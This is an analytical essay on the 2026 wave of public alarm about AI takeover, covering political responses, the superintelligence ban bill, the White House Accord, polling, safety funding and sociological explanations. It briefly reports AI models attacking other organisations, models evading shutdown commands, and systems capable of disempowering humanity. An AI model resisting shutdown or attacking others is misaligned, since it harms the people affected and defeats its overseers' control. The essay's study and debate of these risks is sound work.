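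David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, replied that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know it was "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour. The July statement had already given the companies' reason for not slowing down alone: whoever does so falls behind. But a chief executive who believes that disaster may be six months away has some reason to accept falling behind, and the only thing Anthropic committed to do on its own was to let in the evaluators.

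### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Trump spent the following days rejecting the idea. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on Sunday the 13th he spoke of "negative forces" predicting things that would not happen. On Monday he published six posts on his network, Truth Social. *'I am the hoax buster'* (RTL Today, 2026) quotes him as calling the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" a hoax, and comparing it to global warming and the investigation of his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

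His one argument was that the United States must not lose to China. Amodei had accepted much the same constraint two days earlier, so the two men disagreed mainly about whether there was any danger to weigh against it. The Chinese government also issued warnings that weekend, but Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was worried that foreign powers would use AI to threaten social order, and he named Claude Mythos as an example. Feigenbaum had aroused a similar fear of foreign machines in the 1980s, when the rival was Japan.

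No previous president had needed to deny that machines were about to take over. In 2023 the White House took up the subject within months, and Trump's 2025 order on AI did not mention it. By mid-September 2026 share prices had fallen, the UN Security Council had scheduled a meeting on AI, and King Charles was preparing to receive the heads of AI companies in Scotland.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

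Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill at the start of September, several days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have prompted it. They unveiled it on September 23 with endorsements from employees at several of the companies it would restrain. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that on the present course the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

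*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, sets out a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause in work on other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had rules and a way of reviewing models. The department would watch for dangerous abilities, such as evading a command to shut down, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

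Under the definition, an AI system is superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. This is a lower bar than Bostrom's definition, which required a machine to be far better than the best people. The summary doesn't specify whether the system must match an average person or an expert. If the standard is an average person, a prosecutor might argue that companies were already selling superintelligence in 2026. A separate clause covers any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". That is close to a legal definition of takeover, and it has the advantage that it depends on a system's abilities rather than its goals, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

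The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. But it showed how far the debate had moved since 2024, when Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to switch their models off. In September 2026, Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Other politicians thought to be considering a run for president in 2028 quickly released plans of their own. Opposition to superintelligence crossed party lines, as it had in the autumn of 2025. On 15 September, Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington where Steve Bannon and other Republicans also appeared.

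### The Accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump announced a safety agreement at the White House alongside industry leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

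The Accord's name is misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so the Accord is about AI in general, not specifically machines that surpass people.

The ceremony overstated how much Trump had changed his mind. The Accord gave the government no new power, and the vice-president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the Accord's text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and it borrowed from Amodei's first step the principle that outsiders should check the companies' work. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as the end of the matter and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

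On the 29th, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company, months before its models attacked other organisations. If that is right, OpenAI's weak point was how managers responded to warnings rather than a shortage of people checking for danger, and an outside evaluator helps with that only if someone has to act on the findings. A day earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list a wide range of risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but very few have listed this one.

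### Why this resignation and not the others

Coxon's argument was not new, and people better known than he was had made it before:

| Who | When | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, on leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | 159 million in about two days |
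| Evan Hubinger, in support of Coxon | September 2026 | 41 million |

Hubinger had been posting similar warnings for years before 2026. In a 2022 talk, he guessed that a model that thought it could kill people would do so. His message was the same in 2026, so either the audience or the way the message reached it must have changed.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that earlier warnings circulated among people who already cared, then faded. Coxon's warning spread further because two events in 2026, the Hugging Face attack and the Navier–Stokes result, had persuaded people outside the industry that AI might matter to them. Lambert adds that fear spreads easily because it is the simplest story to tell.

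Lambert thinks some coordination helped. Coxon had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive story before he posted, and Lambert suspects he also asked campaigners to spread the news. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts that AI will soon become extremely dangerous, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. But Lambert does not believe anyone planned the scale of what followed. Advance publicity is normal, and many earlier well-publicised warnings had little effect.

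Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres, which AI companies were building across the United States. Several polling groups found that public opinion turned against the data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was not a good thing to build them quickly, and 77% were worried about the price of electricity. When Hinton left Google in 2023, there was no such resentment to strengthen the response to his warning.

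This explains why people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies, but not why they fixed on extinction. Someone who objects to a higher electricity bill has no particular reason to fear a superintelligence. The timing also doesn't quite fit, since opinion was already turning in February, yet hardly anyone noticed when Sharma resigned that month. Lichtenberg's comparison with 2023 needs correcting too. Hinton's departure may have drawn less attention on X, but an extinction statement, an executive order and an international summit followed within six months, which is more than has followed Coxon's post so far.

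Lichtenberg also considers whether chance played a large part. In what economists call an "information cascade", people sensibly copy one another until the copying carries no information. Suppose two people have said publicly that a danger is real. A third privately doubts it but agrees with them, reasoning that two opinions outweigh one. A fourth then sees three people in agreement, although only two of them were reporting what they thought. Whether a cascade starts can depend on something as trivial as which accounts share a post in its first hour. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the 159 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon being right.

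The support from Hubinger and Benton was evidence because they worked on the problem and were not just repeating what others had said. Their confirmation is also the clearest difference between Coxon's resignation and Sharma's. But the two posts also differed in timing, publicity and probably luck, and we can't know which difference mattered most.

### Doubts about the argument itself

Lambert believed that Coxon was sincere but wrong about extinction, which Lambert considered too unlikely to be worth discussing. He took other disasters seriously, including cyber-attacks on essential services and engineered diseases, and complained that people say "existential risk" when they mean quite different things. He also thought that many employees at the leading laboratories, above all at Anthropic, had lost touch with the outside world. He wrote that friends who worked elsewhere agreed that these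 people had "a religious energy".

That last remark is a reason to be careful with the insiders' estimates, but it doesn't show that they are too high. People who work among believers may exaggerate a danger, but they also see systems that nobody else has seen. Lambert conceded that the same people had repeatedly been right about AI's progress when others, including him, had expected less.

Lambert's more substantial objection was to the idea that AI will improve itself ever faster. The usual argument is that progress is already fast, that it already depends on AI tools, and that these tools already surpass people in areas such as mathematics, so AI will take over more of the work until it is superhuman at everything. He thought this argument left out the human bottlenecks in building a model, such as deciding who gets to use the computers. He also thought AI's abilities would stay uneven,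 with superhuman skill at mathematics and programming alongside poor intuition and little creativity. He called the result "lossy self-improvement", meaning that each round of improvement helps but much of the benefit is lost.

This is the old disagreement about the fourth step in Good's argument, or about what Bostrom called recalcitrance, but machines were now doing some of the research and people could measure the result. In November METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the difference.

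The finding supports Amodei's claim that progress had sped up and counts against the view that AI's contribution to research was trivial. It doesn't settle the argument with Lambert, because a single doubling would be expected either early in an intelligence explosion or if AI gave researchers a large boost that later levelled off. The estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, the kind at which Lambert expected AI to do best. Whether the rate doubles again, and how soon, would distinguish the two views.

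### What people told pollsters that autumn

In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% said AI threatened humanity's future. The questions were worded differently, so the rise could be anything from negligible to fairly large. YouGov's 43% in June 2025 is less comparable because that poll asked about AI causing the end of the human race, which is a stronger claim than that AI could threaten survival.

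An AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, held that view, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Trump's posts had therefore not persuaded most Republicans that there was no reason to slow down. But people can want slower development because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills, without ever thinking about takeover.

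Both polls named the danger or the complaint before asking about it, so they share the weakness of the 2023 polls.

### October to early December

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, this time proposing a law. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

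The waiting period targets the loop that Good described. If a laboratory would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch each cycle to between eight and nine months. Evaluators could examine the new model during the wait, before it influenced its successor. If AI's help cut the cycle to two months, the same wait would at least double it. The rule thus slows fast progress proportionally more than slow progress, which is what someone worried about an intelligence explosion would want. It would be difficult to enforce, because someone has to decide what counts as "much stronger" and detect when engineers ask the new model for advice. Amodei still opposed a general pause, and Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture.

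Governments outside the United States also kept attention on the subject. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The 2023 Bletchley declaration had been just as weak, but 28 countries had signed it, including the United States and China. Two weeks after the Paris Call, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief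 calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

It is harder to judge whether the public was still paying attention by then. The large view counts all date from the first days after Coxon's post, and posts on X almost always get most of their views in their first days, so a later fall would be normal. The events of November do not settle the question either, because officials write declarations and companies meet deadlines whether or not anyone is reading about them, as they did through the quieter months of 2024 and 2025. Answering it would take a count like Fast and Horvitz's, which measures coverage as a share of all AI coverage, because news about AI in general was also growing that autumn.

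The Accord did gain some deadlines. The White House said on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies would choose their auditors a month before anyone had settled what the auditors should check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had already complained of a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain from a stricter rule, but her question is fair because the companies can choose and pay their own inspectors.

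## Money, staff and explanations of what lasts

Nobody seems to have published a single series of figures for AI safety spending from 2000 to 2026. Several people have added up grants or budgets for a few years at a time, each using a different definition, and their estimates begin in 2014. For earlier years, *Timeline of AI safety* names the main donors but gives no yearly totals. Spending must have been small, because even in 2014 two institutes, in Oxford and Berkeley, did almost all the work and spent $1.75 million between them.

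That figure comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post that counted organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. It left out computer scientists who worked on similar problems for other reasons. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, covers grants for research on risks from advanced AI and excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, has a looser scope and includes, for example, a funder whose AI programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

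| Year | Estimated spending | What the estimate covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Groups working explicitly on existential risk from superintelligence | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | Same | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Same | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | Same | AI Impacts |
| 2019 | About $40 million | AI safety spending by effective altruists | 80,000 Hours, a careers charity |
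| 2024 | $111 million | Grants for research on risks from advanced AI | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2025 | About $550 million | Grants by the main funders, loosely defined | Sum of figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion (expected) | Same | Sum of figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin* |

The fivefold jump between 2024 and 2025 is partly due to a change in what was counted. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, accounts for $63.6 million of the 2024 total and $400 million of the 2025 total. The first figure covers only research, while the second covers all public grants from two of its funds, one of them for global catastrophic risks in general. But some of the growth is real. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The 2026 total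 is the least reliable because it is partly extrapolated. For example, Longview's expected $350 million is roughly double what it directed in the first half of the year.

Totals also depend on whether a count records money when a donor promises it or when someone spends it. Musk gave $10 million in January 2015, but AI Impacts estimated that the field spent only about $3.3 million that year, because it assumed that the universities spent none of their share before 2016. In the same post, AI Impacts warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the first grants would run out. If the estimate for 2019 is even roughly right, other donors had more than replaced that money by then.

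The table omits most of companies' and governments' own spending. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). It multiplies the number of researchers by their average salary, then doubles the result to cover overheads. The estimate is probably too low because these companies use far more computing power than charities do. Company salaries, however, inflate the totals. A researcher who moves from a charity to a company may cost ten times as much, so measured spending rises even if the amount of research doesn't.

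### Whose money it was

Peter Thiel appears to have stopped giving after 2015, and Open Philanthropy took over as the main donor in 2016. The next table uses the same two sources as the last three rows of the previous table.

| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 57% | 73% | 56% |
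| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | Not listed | 11% | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Not listed | 0% | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | Not listed | 5% | 6% |
| Others | | 31% | 5% | 3% |

Two fortunes, one from Facebook and one from Skype, supplied about 69% of the grants in 2024. Their true share was a little higher, because Open Philanthropy also gave money to some of the "others". For example, it paid for a quarter of a $20 million National Science Foundation programme.

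Coefficient Giving sees a problem in providing what it calls "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it hopes other donors will correct its blind spots. Many of its main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help them get there.

The field looks much less dependent on one donor when company and government money is counted. If the four companies spent $32 million in 2024 and Britain spread the £100 million for its AI institute over five years, or about $25 million a year, Open Philanthropy's share of the total would fall from 57% to about 38%.

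The staff lists behind the 2025 estimate of 1,100 full-time workers support the same conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute was the largest employer, with about 75 people. Together with the European and American government offices, it employed roughly 12% of the total. Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employed another 10%.

The OpenAI Foundation is a new source of money, but its wealth depends on OpenAI's value. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce its grants, as the collapse of FTX reduced others in 2022. Large gifts may also take years to reach researchers. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, but made only about $5 million in AI safety grants in 2024.

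### People and papers

At the end of 2016 the largest research group in the field, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google's main AI group probably had about one each. By 2022 the field had about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in policy and other non-technical work. By 2025 it had about 600 technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work.

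These later figures count people at organisations known for AI safety, and the staff numbers are estimated mainly from their websites. Readers quickly found errors in both directions. Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley was listed with 10 technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The lists also leave out many Chinese groups and academics who do safety research under another name. Company teams are especially hard to count from outside. Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, still a tiny share of the industry.

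Counts of papers disagree far more, because researchers disagree about what AI safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the view that it includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would include a paper on stopping a driverless car from misreading a dirty road sign. Many people in the field use the term much more narrowly, for research on catastrophes caused by future systems. The Emerging Technology Observatory's count, which works out at about 7,500 articles a year, reflects the broad view, while the 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues kept reflect the narrow one.

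No yearly count of papers covers the whole period since 2000. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, records almost nothing before 2012 and a burst between 2015 and 2017. But its graph reflects how many events its compiler collected, so it is better evidence of when topics appeared than of how much work people did. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort AI companies' publications by title alone, and a title seldom reveals whether an author was worried about takeover.

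These figures are flawed, but they all show that the field grew between 2016 and 2022, when newspapers gave takeover risk little coverage. Any explanation of what lasts has to account for that growth as well as for the surges in attention.

### Visible advances in AI

Perhaps people worry about machines when they can see them improving. Warnings about extinction, for example, filled the media within months of ChatGPT's release. Something similar happened with climate change. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar found that scientists' warnings attracted little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of summer 1988. Maratea, in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, draws on this work to argue that warnings do best when they "piggyback" on dramatic events. Ungar also noted that audiences become less receptive once their concern about the event eases.

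One explanation is that a wave of attention creates lasting institutions if the technology keeps improving after the headlines fade, because researchers then have new systems to study and donors have new reasons to fund them. That fits the years after 2015, when neural networks improved steadily. It also fits the years after Bill Joy's 2000 essay, when robots made no comparable progress.

The expert systems of the 1980s are hard to reconcile with the idea that advances in AI cause waves of concern about takeover. They brought the field publicity and billions of dollars, but no surge of concern. GPT-3 didn't cause one in 2020 either, although it impressed specialists. It is plausible that people are frightened only by advances in which a machine seems to think or act for itself, but those advances are much easier to identify after the public has reacted. The explanation also leaves out funders,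 who had to decide that the danger was worth paying people to work on.

### Patrons and a community that trained people

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues concentrate on that step in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which appeared in a 2024 special issue of the journal First Monday. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its members, they argue, keep it going through four activities:

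- Online forums and career advice bring in newcomers.
- Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive give the work urgency.
- Research papers, often shared on the same forums, turn moral concerns into technical problems.
- Prize competitions reward people for working on the questions that the community considers important.

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student realises that the same community influences how companies, universities, journalists and politicians think about AI. Because its members are spread across these groups, they can keep promoting its ideas after any one funder disappears. Ahmed and colleagues note that the community was "still going strong" after the FTX Future Fund closed.

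Training new researchers can be cheap. In the summer of 2023, SERI MATS, a programme in which experienced researchers mentor newcomers, accepted about 60 of 460 applicants. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the programme cost less than $1 million. At that price, even a modest donor could noticeably enlarge a field of a few hundred people.

Freethink published a more hostile version of this argument. The article holds Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk, and criticises journalists for rarely mentioning them. It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying in 2024 that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka has an interest in making the forum sound important, but his claim has some support, since Shane Legg,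 a founder of DeepMind, was an early contributor.

If patrons and training determine what lasts, a wave should leave institutions behind when somebody is ready to hire and teach the people it attracts. Wiener and Joy had neither students in the subject nor donors for it, and left no institute. The explanation also fits 2016 to 2022 well, because neither the donors nor the forums depended on newspaper coverage. If it is right, what survives should also suit the patrons, who paid for research on alignment rather than, for example, campaigns for shorter working hours.

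Money and staff explain why concern about takeover lasts much better than they explain when the public pays attention. Most of the community concerned with this risk was in place by 2009, but few outsiders heard of it for another five years. The most influential converts of 2023, Hinton and Bengio, had made their careers outside that community, and Hinton said that the speed of progress in his own field had changed his mind. It is also unclear whether donors created the concern or paid because they, like others, found the arguments convincing.

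People need something like training programmes, prizes and a shared culture to study anything for long, and physicists have them too. This account therefore doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, as critics sometimes use it to suggest. A better criticism is that a close community may stop noticing its mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps gave up some of its strengths too. The most obvious strength they may have lost is peer review by sceptical strangers.

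### Converts of high standing

Another explanation gives more credit to the people who raised the alarm. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed steps towards global governance of AI less than two weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023. He presented them as a direct response to the statement, and said the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it".

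Politicians have practical reasons to listen to the experts who built the technology. Few politicians can judge a neural network themselves, and any regulation will need the cooperation of the companies and scientists it covers. A wave of alarm should therefore lead to new public bodies when these experts join it, and to little when they stay out. That fits 1960, when Samuel contradicted Wiener and no government acted, and 2023, when Hinton and Bengio signed the statement and two governments set up institutes.

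But eminent people seem to get a hearing more reliably than they get lasting results. Joy's standing got him headlines within days but did not lead to an institution devoted to AI. Hinton's standing, if anything, rose when he won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, yet Trump revoked Biden's order on AI a few months later. Eminent people also disagree. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, did not have the same fears, so a politician who deferred to prize-winners would not have known what to do.

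Fisher and Severini raise a deeper objection, that knowing how today's systems work isn't enough to predict how a machine that matches people in all areas would behave, because nobody has built one. They think the disagreement is largely about how technology develops over the long run, a subject on which computer scientists have no special authority. Hinton himself, partly joking, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and called himself "mildly depressed". Mood would be a poor basis for global governance. But AI experts do know whether anyone has a working method for controlling such a machine, and many of them have said that nobody does.

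### Companies with something to gain

Some critics think alarm about AI takeover serves AI companies. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which may attract investors and customers. Regulation may also help the companies that can afford to comply. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accused some chief executives of wanting "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition with start-ups and freely available models. Andreessen himself invests in AI and could lose money from regulation.

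People with no such investments have made related charges. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites an Australian Financial Review article in which a founder of Google Brain accused big technology companies of lying about the danger of extinction. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the First Monday issue containing Ahmed's paper, wrote that the power and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can say in their main publications (Hendrix 2024, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Their claim is broader than Andreessen's because it doesn't require any executive to be insincere.

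The timing gives the charge some support. In May 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of most rivals, Altman told the Senate how an agency might license AI systems. If commercial interest is the main cause, a wave should leave behind voluntary promises and bodies that companies can influence, and these should weaken once they become expensive to maintain. In July 2026 a report by the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. The institute campaigns for stricter laws, so its low grades are no surprise, but anyone can check whether commitments weakened by comparing a company's old promises with its new ones.

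The explanation doesn't account for the alarm in general, though, because some of the people who raised it had nothing to sell. Good and Wiener owned no AI company. Hinton and Coxon gave up jobs at AI companies. The first institutes were founded when there was hardly an industry to promote. In 1960, IBM could have advertised the power of its machines by agreeing with Wiener, but it disagreed with him.

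Companies have also fought regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Andreessen's cartel would require rules that burden start-ups most, but SB 1047 applied only to developers of the largest models, as does the law California passed a year later. A critic can rightly answer that a company may welcome alarm in general while opposing any particular rule, but a theory that fits both support for a law and opposition to it is very difficult to test. Swoboda and colleagues observe that criticism of talk about existential risk gets extensive press coverage but much less academic attention, which may be why nobody has stated this version precisely.

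### Competition for limited space

The last explanation comes from sociology and predates the modern debate about AI. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, began by observing that how much harm a problem does is a poor guide to how much attention it gets. They asked, for example, why the fate of laboratory animals troubled the public more than the destruction of native peoples in Latin America. A problem can also drop out of discussion without improving.

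They answer that problems compete for space in "public arenas", which include newspapers, courts, legislatures, films, foundations and scientific societies. Each arena has a "carrying capacity", the number of problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has a limited number of columns, a congressional committee has limited days for hearings, and a foundation has limited money. Individuals also have limited time, money and even compassion to spare. Success in one arena makes success in others more likely, so a few problems come to dominate many arenas, while most never get a place in any.

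Maratea lists five things that help a problem win:

1. Its advocates present it dramatically.
2. They keep finding new angles, because audiences tire of repetition.
3. Powerful political or economic interests take it up.
4. It suits the routines of the arena, such as a newspaper's deadlines.
5. It connects with worries that are already widespread in the culture.

Takeover risk rates well on drama and, because of HAL and Skynet, on culture. It rated poorly on novelty for decades, because the argument hardly changed from 1965 until AI systems existed that could illustrate it.

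People also compete over how to define a problem. In Hilgartner and Bosk's example, people can blame deaths from drink-driving on reckless drivers, flimsy cars, badly designed roads or a lack of public transport. Each definition implies a different remedy and different people to carry it out. The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics looks similar. Money goes to alignment researchers if the problem is machines that pursue the wrong goals, and to regulators and civil-rights groups if it is companies that ignore the people they harm.

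Hilgartner and Bosk rejected models, such as Downs's cycle, in which every problem passes through a fixed sequence of stages. They argued that a problem can be at several stages at once and that its fate depends on the problems it competes with. Hudson's *Celebrity status* reproduces a hierarchy of problems from a later summary. A few problems are famous, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and the rest stay marginal. Takeover risk was in the middle group from 2016 to 2022.

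On this model, a wave leaves institutions behind when its advocates win places in arenas where turnover is slow. A newspaper fills its pages anew each day, while a foundation may commit money for five years and a government agency has staff who expect to be there next year. This fits the jobs debate of the early 1960s, which won a place in government, and Wiener's warnings, which did not. It also fits the field's growth after 2015, because a few foundations had made room for it and didn't have to do so again each day. The model overlaps here with the account of patrons and community, but it adds that an alarm with a good argument and capable advocates may still leave nothing behind because other issues took the available places.

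The evidence for crowding out is mixed. Neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor the Swedish count of articles shows present harms clearly losing out to existential risk. Hilgartner and Bosk could reply that AI as a whole was taking space from other news. The internet seems to weaken the idea of fixed capacity further, since websites can always add more articles. But Maratea, who studied blogs, points out that readers still have limited time and that a small number of blogs get most of the attention. LessWrong kept the argument about takeover risk going among people who already cared about it, but did not bring it to a mass audience.

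The five advantages are also easier to apply in hindsight, because almost any famous problem will turn out to have been dramatic and had powerful supporters. A prediction made in advance would be a fairer test. If the model is right, for instance, a major war or a deep recession would push takeover out of the news however fast AI was improving, while foundations and agencies that had already committed their money would mostly carry on.
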